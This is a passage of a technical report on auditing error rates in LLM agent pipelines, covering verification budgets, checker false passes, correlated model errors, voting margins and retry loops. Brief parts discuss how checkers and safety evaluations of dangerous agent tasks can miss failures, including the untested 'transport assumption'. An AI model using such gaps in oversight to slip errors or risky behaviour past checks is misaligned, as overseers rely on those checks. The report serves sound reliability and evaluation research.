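| LLM checker | Only that the model judged the work correct | Convincing errors pass, and verdicts change between runs | Yes, of passes and fails, repeated whenever the model or prompt changes |

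## Deciding whether the measured error rate is small enough to ignore

Nearly every kind of check lets some wrong outputs through, so a designer has to decide how many are too many. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik accept the erasure-only model only if wrong-output rates are negligible relative to the target reliability, but they don't say what counts as negligible. That threshold depends mostly on how many outputs each result relies on.

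### A budget for wrong outputs

Suppose each finished result relies on 20 surviving outputs, and at most 1% of results may contain an error. Ten thousand results then rely on 200,000 outputs. If 0.05% of those are wrong, there are 100 wrong outputs, and they can spoil at most 100 results, or 1%. They spoil fewer if several fall in the same result. In general, if a result relies on m surviving outputs with a wrong-output rate of δ:

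chance that at least one of them is wrong ≤ mδ

δ can therefore be at most the target divided by m. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, because errors that occur together only reduce the number of spoiled results. A more exact calculation barely changes the limit. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of steps in which the system keeps each result that passes a check. For 20 steps and a 1% target, its exact limit is 0.0502%, compared with 0.05% from simple division.

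If roles have different error rates, the designer multiplies each role's number of outputs m by its error rate δ and adds up the results. Verdicts from a proof kernel add practically nothing to this sum if people have audited the formal statements. If 15 of the 20 outputs are kernel verdicts, the other five can each be wrong 0.2% of the time.

The target usually has to cover missing results too. If the erasure-only model predicts that 0.8% of results will stay unresolved, a 1% target leaves 0.2% for wrong ones, and the budget for δ falls to 0.01%. The budget should also keep the failures added by wrong outputs small compared with the differences between designs. A predicted advantage of 0.3 percentage points means little if wrong outputs could add 1 percentage point to either design's failure rate.

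Improving a design can make wrong outputs a larger share of the remaining failures. Liu, Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical chain of 100 steps in which a check rejects half of all attempts, the system tries each step up to 12 times, and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. About 2.4% of runs fail because a step runs out of attempts, and wrong results spoil up to 2%. Allowing 20 attempts per step reduces failures from running out of attempts to about 0.01% of runs, but wrong results still spoil up to 2%, because retrying doesn't make an accepted result more likely to be correct. An erasure-only model, which ignores wrong accepted results, would predict almost perfect reliability for the chain with 20 attempts per step.

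### Counting the outputs behind a result

The number m should include every surviving output that could change the result. In the four-step proof from the beginning, two workers and two checks gave verdicts, so m is 4 for the complete set of labels. If each verdict had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 4%.

In a large network, m depends on whether the target applies to every claim or to a share of them. If all 1,000 claims in a network must have the right label, m is at least 1,000. Density evolution predicts the share of claims with a wrong label, so the matching target is a limit on that share, and m is then the number of outputs that can affect one claim.

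The number of outputs a label can depend on, m, grows quickly with each round of messages. Suppose three checks cover each claim and each check covers six claims. After one round, a claim's label can depend on its own worker, three checks and the workers on 15 other claims, or 19 outputs in total. After two rounds it can depend on 199. For a target of 1% wrong labels, the maximum allowed δ falls from 0.053% to 0.005%. These limits are cautious, because some of those outputs will be missing and many others won't affect the label. But to use a smaller m, a designer has to work out which errors wouldn't make the label wrong, and the erasure-only model can't be used for that.

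### Comparing the upper bound with the budget

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik state their condition in terms of the error rates found in the audit. Taken literally, the condition would hold after any audit that found no errors, even an audit of ten outputs. On many of the office tasks in *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an agent did no damage in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate still reaches 36.9%. With 16 damage-free runs, it reaches 20.6%.

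The designer should therefore compare the budget with the upper confidence bound. Under the zero-error rule, lowering that bound to 0.05% takes about 5,990 labels that show no errors, or 500 hours of work at five minutes each. Even a worker whose true error rate is 0.01%, a fifth of the budget, would have only a 55% chance of getting through that many labels without an error.

If the designer only cares about the total error rate across several roles, auditors can bound that total directly instead of bounding each role separately. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a joint bound for software made of different components, without assuming that the components fail independently. If every component must work and no test fails, the 95% upper bound for the whole system is about 3 divided by the number of tests on the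 least-tested component. For example, if twenty components each pass 300 tests, the bound for the system is about 1%.

The same reasoning applies when each result uses a role several times. For a 1% target, auditors need about 300 clean labels for each output the result relies on. If a result relies on 15 worker outputs and 5 checker verdicts, they need about 4,500 clean labels for the worker and 1,500 for the checker. The total is about the same as for 20 outputs from a single role.

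### Auditing finished results instead

If the system already exists, auditors can label its finished results, and a sample of 299 with no errors is enough to support an error rate below 1%. The component audit needs 20 times as many labels. Auditing finished results also accounts for errors that tend to occur together, errors that spread, and errors that a later step repairs, so auditors don't have to count m.

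Auditing finished results instead of individual outputs saves a lot of work when auditors can judge each result directly, for example by comparing a final number with a trusted one. It saves no work if they have to read all 20 outputs behind each result, since auditing 299 results would then mean reading 5,980 outputs.

Bishop and Povyakalo find the same twentyfold difference for a system of 20 different components that must all work. The difference is smaller if the system can tolerate a failure. A majority vote among three different programs needs only 1.5 times as many component tests as tests of the whole system.

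Component audits are still useful for designs that nobody has built. Bishop and Povyakalo developed their method for cases like the computerized protection systems at the Sizewell B and Hinkley Point C nuclear power stations, where testers could get the hardware for only one component. A designer of LLM systems may want to compare dozens of arrangements of the same few roles, and one component audit can cover them all if each arrangement relies on no more than 20 outputs. Auditing finished results takes 299 labels per design, so component audits need fewer labels only when there are more than 20 designs, but they also avoid having to build and run each one. A sensible compromise is to use component audits to choose a design, build it, and then audit its finished results.

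A component audit predicts the new design's behavior only if the error rates carry over to it. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in safety testing. Evaluators place an AI agent at prepared points in a dangerous task, and it fails every time. To conclude that the agent would rarely complete the task in deployment, they must assume that it is no more likely to succeed from the situations it reaches in deployment than from the prepared points. The paper calls this the transport assumption and notes that the audit doesn't test it.

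For a worker, the equivalent assumption is that it will make errors no more often on the inputs it gets in the new design than on the audited ones. This could easily be false if auditors tested it on tidy claims written by people and the new design gives it another LLM's drafts. Auditors can reduce the risk by running the upstream roles on a few hundred tasks and auditing the worker on those roles' outputs.

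### How a false pass spreads

The budget counts any wrong output as a spoiled result, and the four-step proof shows why this caution is reasonable. Step 3 is flawed, the workers on steps 3 and 4 abstain, and the first check, which covers steps 1 to 3, should fail.

| First check's verdict | Labels for steps 1 to 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail (correct) | valid, valid, flawed, valid | The system finds the flaw |
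| None (time-out) | valid, valid, unresolved, valid | Someone still has to examine step 3 |
| Pass (wrong) | valid, valid, valid, valid | The system accepts a flawed proof |

A passing AND check certifies every claim it covers, so one false pass is enough to label step 3 valid. In an erasure-only model, we can at worst lose the check's verdict, and the user can then see that step 3 is unresolved.

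When checks can produce false passes, each extra check on a flawed claim is another chance to certify it by mistake. The erasure-only model leaves out this risk. In that model, another check can only help, because it may settle a claim that would otherwise stay open. If three checks cover a flawed claim and each has a false-pass rate of 1%, the chance that at least one wrongly passes it is up to 3%. With ten checks, the chance is up to 10%. If 5% of all claims are flawed, three checks could wrongly certify up to 0.15% of all claims (0.05 × 0.03), which exceeds a target of 0.1%.

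A false pass can also make the system blame a sound claim when a check correctly fails, as the worker's false report did in the earlier version of the proof.

### Contradictions as an alarm

Sometimes the outputs themselves reveal that something is wrong. Suppose the first check wrongly passes, as before, but the second check doesn't time out. It covers steps 2, 3 and 4, and it correctly fails. The log now contains three verdicts that can't all be true:

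- The first check's pass means that steps 1, 2 and 3 are valid.
- The third check's pass means that steps 1 and 4 are valid.
- The second check's fail means that step 2, 3 or 4 is flawed.

At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, and we can tell that without labels. But we can't tell which one from the contradiction alone, because the log would look the same if the proof were sound and the second check had wrongly failed it.

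Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that such contradictions are impossible if soundness holds, so their method has no rule for handling them. Software built on it may keep whichever label arrived first, which would hide the problem. Designers should have the software record every contradiction and the outputs involved.

Counting contradictions gives a lower limit on the number of wrong outputs. If a log of 10,000 surviving outputs contains 12 contradictions, no two of which share an output, and no message changed in transit, then at least 12 outputs, or 0.12%, are wrong. That exceeds a budget of 0.05%, so the log fails the test before anyone labels an output. Similarly, if two workers judge the same claims as valid or flawed and disagree on 4% of them, one worker is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 2%.

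*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this idea to cases where only each grader's totals are known. In one example, human experts and GPT-4 each judged 25 pairs of LLM answers, choosing one answer or calling a tie. The experts called 10 ties and GPT-4 called 3. From the totals alone, the method could show that at least one grader was less than about 46% accurate on at least one kind of verdict. GPT-4 was only about 14% accurate on ties, so the alarm was correct but greatly understated the problem. A related paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), emphasizes that these alarms have no false positives.

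### Why a log without contradictions proves little

If two graders disagree, they can't both be perfect. But as Corrada-Emmanuel points out, graders who agree completely could be right about everything, wrong about everything, or anywhere in between.

Many errors never conflict with any other evidence. In the earlier example, three AND checks cover each claim and each check covers four claims. If a worker wrongly reports that a flawed claim is valid, a failing check contradicts the report only if the other three claims are known to be valid. At the rates in that example, each check does this about 20% of the time, so all three checks miss about half of these false reports (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A network with fewer checks or more abstentions would miss a larger share.

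LLMs also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of benchmark results and 42% on another, where random choice would give about 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

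Models have even less room to disagree when the verdict is only valid or flawed, because two wrong verdicts on the same claim are always identical. The models then contradict each other only if they fail on different claims, and these studies give reason to doubt that they usually do.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly isn't much better. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed sets of 50 answers to each of many graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so the rate won't carry over to current systems. But it shows that a model can repeat a wrong answer so consistently that agreement is weak evidence of correctness.

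### Three possible outcomes

Before the audit, the designer sets the budget and searches the log for contradictions. Afterwards, auditors compute lower and upper 95% confidence bounds on δ, allowing for errors they may have missed. The lower Clopper–Pearson bound is the error rate at which an audit of the same size would have only a 5% chance of finding at least as many errors as this one did. The examples in the table use a budget of 0.05%.

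| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use the erasure-only model | The upper bound is within the budget | No errors in 5,990 labels: the upper bound is 0.05% |
| Audit more | The budget lies between the two bounds | No errors in 1,000 labels: δ is between 0% and 0.30% |
| Change the model | The lower bound is above the budget, or contradictions alone show that δ is | Three errors in 1,000 labels: δ is between 0.08% and 0.77% |

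When the budget is this small, the most likely outcome is a need for more auditing. Repeated looks at the results make a wrong pass more likely, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) also stresses, so auditors should use a confidence sequence or decide in advance how often they will look. With two planned looks that each use half of the 5% error probability, passing at the first look takes about 7,380 clean labels, compared with 5,990 for a single look.

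If the extra labels cost too much and the system already exists, the designer can audit finished results instead. If the system doesn't exist yet, the erasure-only model remains unjustified, and the designer should treat the case like the third outcome. An error rate above the budget doesn't prove that the system will miss its target, because a vote or a later step may repair some errors. But the erasure-only model can't represent the errors or the repairs, so the designer can't use it to show that the system will meet the target.

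## Designing a system when wrong outputs cannot be ignored

If the audit can't show that wrong outputs are within the budget, the designer can either use a reliability model that allows for wrong outputs or change the system so that fewer of them get through, for example with a stricter acceptance rule or a vote. Either way, the result depends heavily on how often several agents are wrong about the same thing.

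### The erasure-and-flip model

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik sketch a model in which each output is correct, wrong or missing. Using the conversion given earlier, an output is missing with probability ε, wrong with probability w = (1 − ε)δ, and correct with probability 1 − ε − w.

Each worker role and each checker role has its own w, and each pair of roles has a rate at which the content of messages between them changes in transit. A single w is too coarse for most checkers, so a designer should enter their false-pass and false-fail rates separately.

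Suppose two workers each judge whether a claim is valid. Each is right 90% of the time, wrong 2% of the time and silent 8% of the time, and their failures are independent.

| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one worker | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Use two and accept any verdict unless they conflict | 95.4% | 0.36% | 4.24% |
| Use two and accept only matching verdicts | 81% | 0.04% | 18.96% |

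For the second rule, an erasure-only model with the same 8% would predict no wrong results and only 0.64% unresolved (0.08²). In fact, most of the unresolved claims come from conflicts between the workers, which that model rules out.

Four of the paper's main results no longer hold as they stand once outputs can be wrong:

| Result | What it establishes without wrong outputs | What wrong outputs change |
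|---|---|---|
| Soundness lemma | Every message leaves a claim open or carries its true value | Messages can be false and can contradict each other |
| Stopping-set theorem | The claims still open at the end are the largest group in which no check can settle any member | A false message can settle a claim in the group incorrectly |
| Augmentation theorem | Suitable extra checks prevent any small group of claims from getting stuck | Extra checks can also certify flawed claims |
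| Converse | In large networks, no local method that is never wrong leaves fewer claims open on average | Methods that sometimes guess can leave fewer open |

The last row matters for comparing designs. In the earlier AND network, where 70% of claims are true, about 46 true claims and 31 false ones out of 1,000 stay open. A method that labels all 77 "true" leaves nothing open and makes 31 mistakes. It looks better if a wrong label counts as no worse than a missing one. But a user can see 77 open claims and send them to a person, whereas nothing marks the 31 wrong labels.

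A replacement for density evolution has to track the shares of correct, wrong and erased messages, separately for true and false claims. It also has to account for a second way small networks can fail, which coding theorists call an absorbing set. This is a group of wrong bits in which each bit has more checks supporting it than opposing it, so the decoder doesn't correct them. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik leave the equations for such a replacement to later work. Their method for finding the most valuable improvement under a budget doesn't depend on the type of message, so it should still apply once someone derives those equations.

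Until then, a designer can simulate the network. The simulation draws true values for the claims, makes each output correct, wrong or missing at the audited rates, and then applies the rule the real software would use, including how it handles contradictions. Nobody has to label the outputs, because the simulation generates the true values. The designer should repeat the simulation with rates from both ends of each confidence interval, and with errors that coincide as often as in the audit.

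### Choosing how much to accept

A stricter acceptance rule turns some wrong outputs into missing ones. It also discards correct outputs, so the designer wants the loosest rule that still keeps δ low enough.

Suppose a worker outputs a confidence score with each answer, auditors label 2,000 random outputs, and the designer wants δ below 1%. Before looking at the labels, the designer lists a few confidence thresholds from strictest to loosest.

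| Minimum confidence | Labeled outputs accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.50% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.30% | 0.77% |
| 90% | 1,400 | 7 | 0.50% | 0.94% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 14 | 0.82% | 1.3% |
| None | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The designer works down the list, stops at the first threshold whose upper bound exceeds 1%, and uses the one before it, which is 90%. Going by the observed error rates alone, the designer would have chosen 80%, where the true rate could well be above 1%. Each test can use the full 5% error probability, as when auditors test roles in a fixed order. The first threshold has to accept at least 299 labeled outputs. With fewer, it fails the test even if none of them is wrong.

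This approach is older than LLM agents. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used a binary search over thresholds and divided the error probability among its steps. On ImageNet, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence while still answering for almost 60% of test images. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) adapted the approach to LLM judges and sent low-confidence comparisons to a stronger model. On part of Chatbot Arena, it guaranteed over 80% agreement with people while covering almost 80% of the comparisons.

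In the example, the threshold leaves 30% of the worker's answers missing. The parity network from the first section could fill those gaps if its checks were perfect, since it tolerates up to about 43% missing. But each recovered claim depends on five others, so at an error rate of 0.94% it could be wrong up to 4.7% of the time. A network that derives many claims from one another may therefore need a much stricter threshold than a system that delivers each answer separately.

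A confidence threshold also mostly removes answers to hard claims, which may be false more often than easy ones. But the erasure-only model assumes that a role's outputs go missing equally often whether the claim is true or false. After setting a threshold, the designer should therefore use the existing labeled sample to measure ε separately for true and false claims.

The guarantee covers future outputs only if they resemble the labeled ones. It also can't make a weak confidence score useful. If 2% of the answers in every confidence band were wrong, no threshold would bring δ below 1%, and a stricter threshold would only discard more answers.

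### How MAKER chose its voting margin

Requiring several answers to agree is another strict acceptance rule. MAKER, a system that completed more than a million moves of a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, accepted an answer only when it was k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues chose k from an error rate measured in advance.

Their calculation assumes the worst case, in which all wrong answers to a step are identical. Each vote is then either for the right answer, with probability 1 − δ, or for its only rival. This is the gambler's ruin problem, and the right answer wins with probability

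1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))ᵏ)

The whole task succeeds only if the right answer wins at all s steps, so the probability of success is this expression raised to the power s. For a target probability t, k must be at least

ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln(δ/(1 − δ))

rounded up to a whole number. For a million steps and a 95% chance of success:

| Required lead (k) | Highest error rate allowed per vote |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023% |
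| 3 | 0.37% |
| 4 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% |

Suppose testers sample 1,000 steps and the model gets two wrong. The observed error rate is 0.2%, which suggests k = 3. But the 95% upper confidence bound is 0.63%, and at that error rate a run with k = 3 would succeed only about 77% of the time. The designer should therefore use k = 4, which requires about a third more calls but would succeed 99.8% of the time at an error rate of 0.63%.

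More sampling could justify the smaller lead. If the true error rate is 0.2%, a sample of about 4,000 steps, with eight errors, would bring the upper bound below 0.37%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the cost of labelling those steps compares with the cost of a third more calls on a million steps. In MAKER, labels were almost free because the prompt gave every agent the same fixed strategy and software could work out the correct move. Meyerson and colleagues tested 10,000 random steps. A sample that large would justify k = 3 with as many as 26 errors.

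With k = 3, the system finished the puzzle without an error. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, as the formula predicts. A weaker rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have given a perfect run on the same votes.

### Steps on which the model is usually wrong

The formula treats each vote as an independent draw with the same error rate at every step. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on the 10,000 sampled steps, and no step was wrong both times.

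That result is consistent with independent errors, but also with the two runs being wrong on the same step far more often than independence predicts. With an error rate of one in a thousand, independence predicts an average of 0.01 steps wrong in both runs out of 10,000. By the rule of three, finding none shows only that such steps make up less than about 0.03% of the total. A million-step task could therefore contain up to about 300 of them, while independence predicts one.

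In the full run, errors weren't exactly independent across votes. Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on no more than one or two steps. They found many more such steps when they allowed long responses. Discarding long and malformed responses removed some of the excess.

One step took 18 votes to decide, far more than any other. In sample responses for two losing candidates, the model misidentified the top disk on a peg and proposed the same illegal move, but it described the resulting position differently each time. Because the vote compared moves and positions together, these responses counted as votes for different answers. If the vote had compared only moves, both would have counted for the same wrong move, and the right answer would have had more difficulty winning.

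An average error rate can't rule out steps on which the model is usually wrong. Suppose that on one step in a million, the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time. This adds less than 0.0001 percentage points to the average, which no realistic sample would detect. Yet with k = 3, the right answer wins at that step only once in 730 runs, so the task almost always fails. Raising k makes this worse, because it makes the more common answer even more likely to win. A random sample would have to include 95% of all the steps to have a 95% chance of including that one.

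The system can limit the number of votes on a step. If no answer has won after, say, ten votes, it can treat the step as an erasure and ask a person or another model. This catches steps where the model is undecided, but misses steps where it usually gives the same wrong answer. A model that is wrong 90% of the time gives three wrong answers in a row 73% of the time, and if they match, the vote ends quickly and looks like an easy success.

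As a remedy, Meyerson and colleagues suggest making the votes differ more in future systems, for example by rewording the prompt for each vote. This could help if the exact wording of a prompt causes the error. If the model lacks the knowledge or skill that the step requires, the designer needs a different model or a check that doesn't rely on a vote.

### Carrying intervals into a three-model vote

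MAKER's votes all came from one model. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined a vote among three different models and used a range for each model's failure rate instead of a single number.

The models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard statements for a chemical. A result was correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record. Each model processed nine substances ten times, for a total of 270 calls. The researchers excluded three calls because of server errors. The vote kept each hazard statement that a majority of the available models reported.

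The ranges, which the paper calls envelopes, show how the estimated failure rate changes across a set of reasonable Bayesian priors. They don't include sampling uncertainty, so they are narrower than confidence intervals would be. The overall figures assume that 80% of requests concern substances with two or more hazard statements.

| | Failed runs | Failure-rate envelope, counting runs | Failure-rate envelope, counting substances |
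|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Vote, calculated from the three | n/a | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |

A two-out-of-three vote can only get worse when one of its members gets worse, so calculating it with the low end of every member's range, and then with the high ends, gives the full range for the vote. By this calculation, the vote is much safer than relying on Qwen, but GPT-5-mini alone does at least as well. The two weaker models can outvote the best one when both fail, and the calculation assumes they always do.

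The actual vote failed in only one of 90 runs, which gives an envelope of 1.2% to 5.0%. It did better than predicted mainly because Gemini and Qwen never failed in the same run, whereas about three such runs would be expected if their errors were independent. The lack of overlap is weak evidence about how their errors are related, because all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others. With only seven multi-statement substances, Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that the two models' failures would fall on different substances by chance four times in seven.

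They also allow the vote-counting component itself to fail. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability Φ, the system's failure rate is

v + (1 − v)Φ

The total can't fall below v, however many models vote. The table assumes v = 0.1%. If v were 5%, the envelope for the vote would rise to between 8.3% and 10.8%, which is about as bad as Gemini alone. The voting rule itself contributed to the one voted failure. A server error lost Gemini's reply, so a hazard statement needed the support of both remaining models, and one had left it out. The calculation didn't include this fallback rule.

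Shared failures have little effect in the paper's sensitivity test. At the highest setting, the upper end of the envelope rises only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the method defines shared failures as a fraction of the best model's failure rate, and GPT-5-mini hardly ever failed. The setting therefore can't represent failures that Gemini and Qwen share but GPT-5-mini doesn't. If all of Gemini's failures on multi-statement substances coincided with Qwen's, two of the three models would fail on at least 10% of those requests, compared with about 4% to 7% if the failures were independent.

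In the last column of the table, Tunctürk and colleagues count each substance once. This column is the better guide to what the data can support, because ten runs on one page carry little more information than one. Counted this way, all the envelopes overlap for the vote and the best model. GPT-5-mini's perfect record covers only nine substances. Even if those were a random sample, which they weren't, the zero-error rule would give an upper bound of 28% on its error rate. A designer choosing between a vote and one good model would learn much more from labeling a few hundred more substances than from repeating the runs.

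### Models that fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that using models from different companies reduces the overlap in their errors only a little. The study covered 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer more often if they shared a developer, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the first leaderboard, the only one with architecture data.

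A designer has to measure how often a particular pair of models fails together, because some similarities would be hard to guess from public information. On the second leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

A worker may also adopt a wrong answer it sees from another worker, making both wrong on an item that only one would have missed alone. Error rates measured on isolated agents can therefore be too low for a team whose members see each other's work. If the design relies on a vote, each worker should answer before seeing the others' answers. If workers have to share work, auditors should sample outputs from the full team.

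### Auditing joint errors

To measure shared errors, auditors give every worker the same items and record which workers get each one wrong. When the task is to judge claims as valid or flawed, auditing many workers takes no more trusted labels than auditing one, because the same label for a claim can be used to grade every worker.

Suppose three workers each judge the same 1,000 claims, and each gets 20 wrong.

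| Workers wrong on a claim | Claims expected if errors were independent | Claims found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 941.2 | 951 |
| One | 57.6 | 41 |
| Two | 1.2 | 5 |
| Three | 0.01 | 3 |

Each of the three workers has a 2% error rate in both columns. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on 1.2 claims (0.12%), but it is wrong on 8 (0.8%). The vote is still more accurate than a single worker.

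The designer can use the same labels to compare other rules. If the system accepts only unanimous verdicts, 951 claims get the right label, 3 get the wrong one, and 46 stay open. In the erasure-and-flip model, ε is then 4.6% and w is 0.3%. The usual upper bound on wrong results is 1.4% of claims for the majority vote and 0.77% for the unanimous rule. These bounds hold whether or not the workers' errors are independent.

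The three claims that fooled every worker are worth examining, because a fourth similar worker probably wouldn't help with them. If they have something in common, such as an ambiguous term, the designer can send claims like that to a person or a different type of check.

The same method works for a worker and a checker. Auditors record whether the checker passed each of the worker's wrong answers, which gives the false-pass rate for that pair. Measuring this rate matters most when both are the same model, since models are especially likely to pass their own errors.

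### When one agent revises another's answer

A joint audit of separate answers isn't enough for a chain in which one agent revises another's work. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, describes such a step by two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a share p of answers is right beforehand, the change in accuracy is

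(1 − p)c − pγ

Auditors need to grade the same items before and after the step, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers the step corrects or how many right answers it makes wrong. In an experiment with two small models on 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 solved the problems again after seeing Mistral's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and did the same damage to 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

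A reviser that helps a weak worker can harm a stronger one. Suppose a reviser corrects 40% of wrong answers (c) and corrupts 3% of right ones (γ). It would raise a worker's accuracy from 90% to 91.3%, but lower a better worker's from 95% to about 94.2%. The break-even accuracy is c/(c + γ), or about 93%. If the rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move any worker's accuracy toward 93%, even if it started higher.

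Reliability models usually assume that rates measured for separate steps combine. With two revising steps, a wrong answer can end up right in two ways. Either the first step fixes it and the second leaves it alone, or the first fails and the second fixes it. The combined correction rate should then be

c₁(1 − γ₂) + (1 − c₁)c₂

This is correct if the second step depends only on whether the answer it receives is right. But the second reviser will probably catch a blatant slip more often than a subtle misreading, even though both may count as wrong.

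Reitich tested the assumption on three samples of 600 generated problems, which included arithmetic at five levels of difficulty and pairs of linear equations. Mistral answered each problem alone, then again after seeing Llama 3.2's solution. Qwen 2.5 then checked the answer and replaced it if it marked it as wrong. Even when all the rates were measured on the same sample, the combined and directly observed rates differed by 3, 13 and 10 percentage points in each sample's worst problem group.

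The more realistic test used rates from two samples to predict final accuracy on the third. With one set of rates for all problems, the prediction was about 12 points too high for the linear equations and 11 points too high for the hardest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each problem group reduced these errors to 2 and 6 points and improved the prediction in all six groups.

Group-specific rates also help when a new design changes the mix of tasks. For a single revising step, pooled and group-specific rates predicted accuracy equally well on the original mix, with an average error of about 0.8 points. When Reitich evaluated each difficulty level separately, the average error was 7.1 points with pooled rates and 3.8 with group-specific rates.

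Adding an agent can also change the error rates of existing steps. In another experiment, Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it was given only the task and the program, and 100 when it was also given material written by Mistral. A designer who measured the reviser alone before adding Mistral's material would have underestimated the corruption rate by a factor of more than three.

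These experiments used small models and short chains, so the sizes of the errors won't carry over to current systems. But differences of several points are far larger than the error budgets in most designs. Rates measured step by step are good enough to reject a design that is clearly worse. To choose between close competitors, the designer should run each complete chain on the same few hundred tasks and compare the graded results.

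## When error rates must be measured again

An audit measures error rates for one model version, one prompt, one mix of tasks and one arrangement of workers and checkers. Designers use the results to improve the system, which can change those rates. For example, a designer who learns that a checker catches 95% of wrong answers may let the worker try again whenever the checker rejects an answer. A larger share of accepted answers may then be wrong, even though the worker and the checker are the same.

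### How retries let more errors through

Suppose a worker attempts 1,000 tasks. On 500 of them, each attempt has an 80% chance of being correct, and the worker never solves the other 500. The checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system delivers the first answer that passes.

The first attempt produces 400 correct answers and 600 wrong ones. The checker passes all 400 correct answers and 30 of the wrong ones, so 7% of accepted answers are wrong. The system then retries mostly tasks that the worker can't solve. Over ten attempts, each of these tasks has a 40% chance of a false pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

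| Attempts allowed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Tasks with no answer | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 30 | 570 | 7% |
| 2 | 476 | 55 | 469 | 10% |
| 5 | 494 | 119 | 387 | 19% |
| 10 | 494 | 207 | 299 | 30% |
| No limit | 494 | 506 | 0 | 51% |

The second attempt is probably worthwhile, since it adds 76 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. The next eight attempts together add 18 correct answers and 152 wrong ones.

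A designer who used average rates would not see this coming. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the usual formulas for a retry loop. If the worker is right with probability p, and α and β are again the checker's false-pass and false-fail rates, then:

- chance that one attempt is accepted: a = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α
- chance that some attempt is accepted within T attempts: 1 − (1 − a)ᵀ
- chance that an accepted answer is correct: p(1 − β)/a

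The formulas are correct for each kind of task separately, but not for an average over easy and impossible ones. The last formula doesn't contain T, so applying it to the average makes retries seem harmless. With the average p of 0.4, the formulas predict that ten attempts will produce an accepted answer for 99.6% of tasks and that 7% of those answers will be wrong. In fact, 70% of tasks get an accepted answer, and 30% of those answers are wrong.

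The result also depends on whether the checker's mistakes are spread evenly across tasks. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false-pass rate as a property of each case, because a checker that misses an error once tends to miss it again. Suppose the checker passes every wrong answer on 5% of the tasks and none on the others. The first attempt again gives 400 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. After ten attempts there are about 495 correct answers and still 30 wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers falls slightly, to 5.7%.

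Auditing only first attempts can't distinguish these two checkers, so auditors have to label several attempts per task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses such a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 attempts per task, to choose how many attempts to allow and how strict the checker should be. On SWE-bench Verified, coding agents solved 2.36 percentage points fewer tasks with settings chosen by assuming the checker was equally accurate on every task than with the best possible settings. Assuming instead that its accuracy could vary by task reduced the gap to 0.33 points.

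### Evidence from code and mathematics

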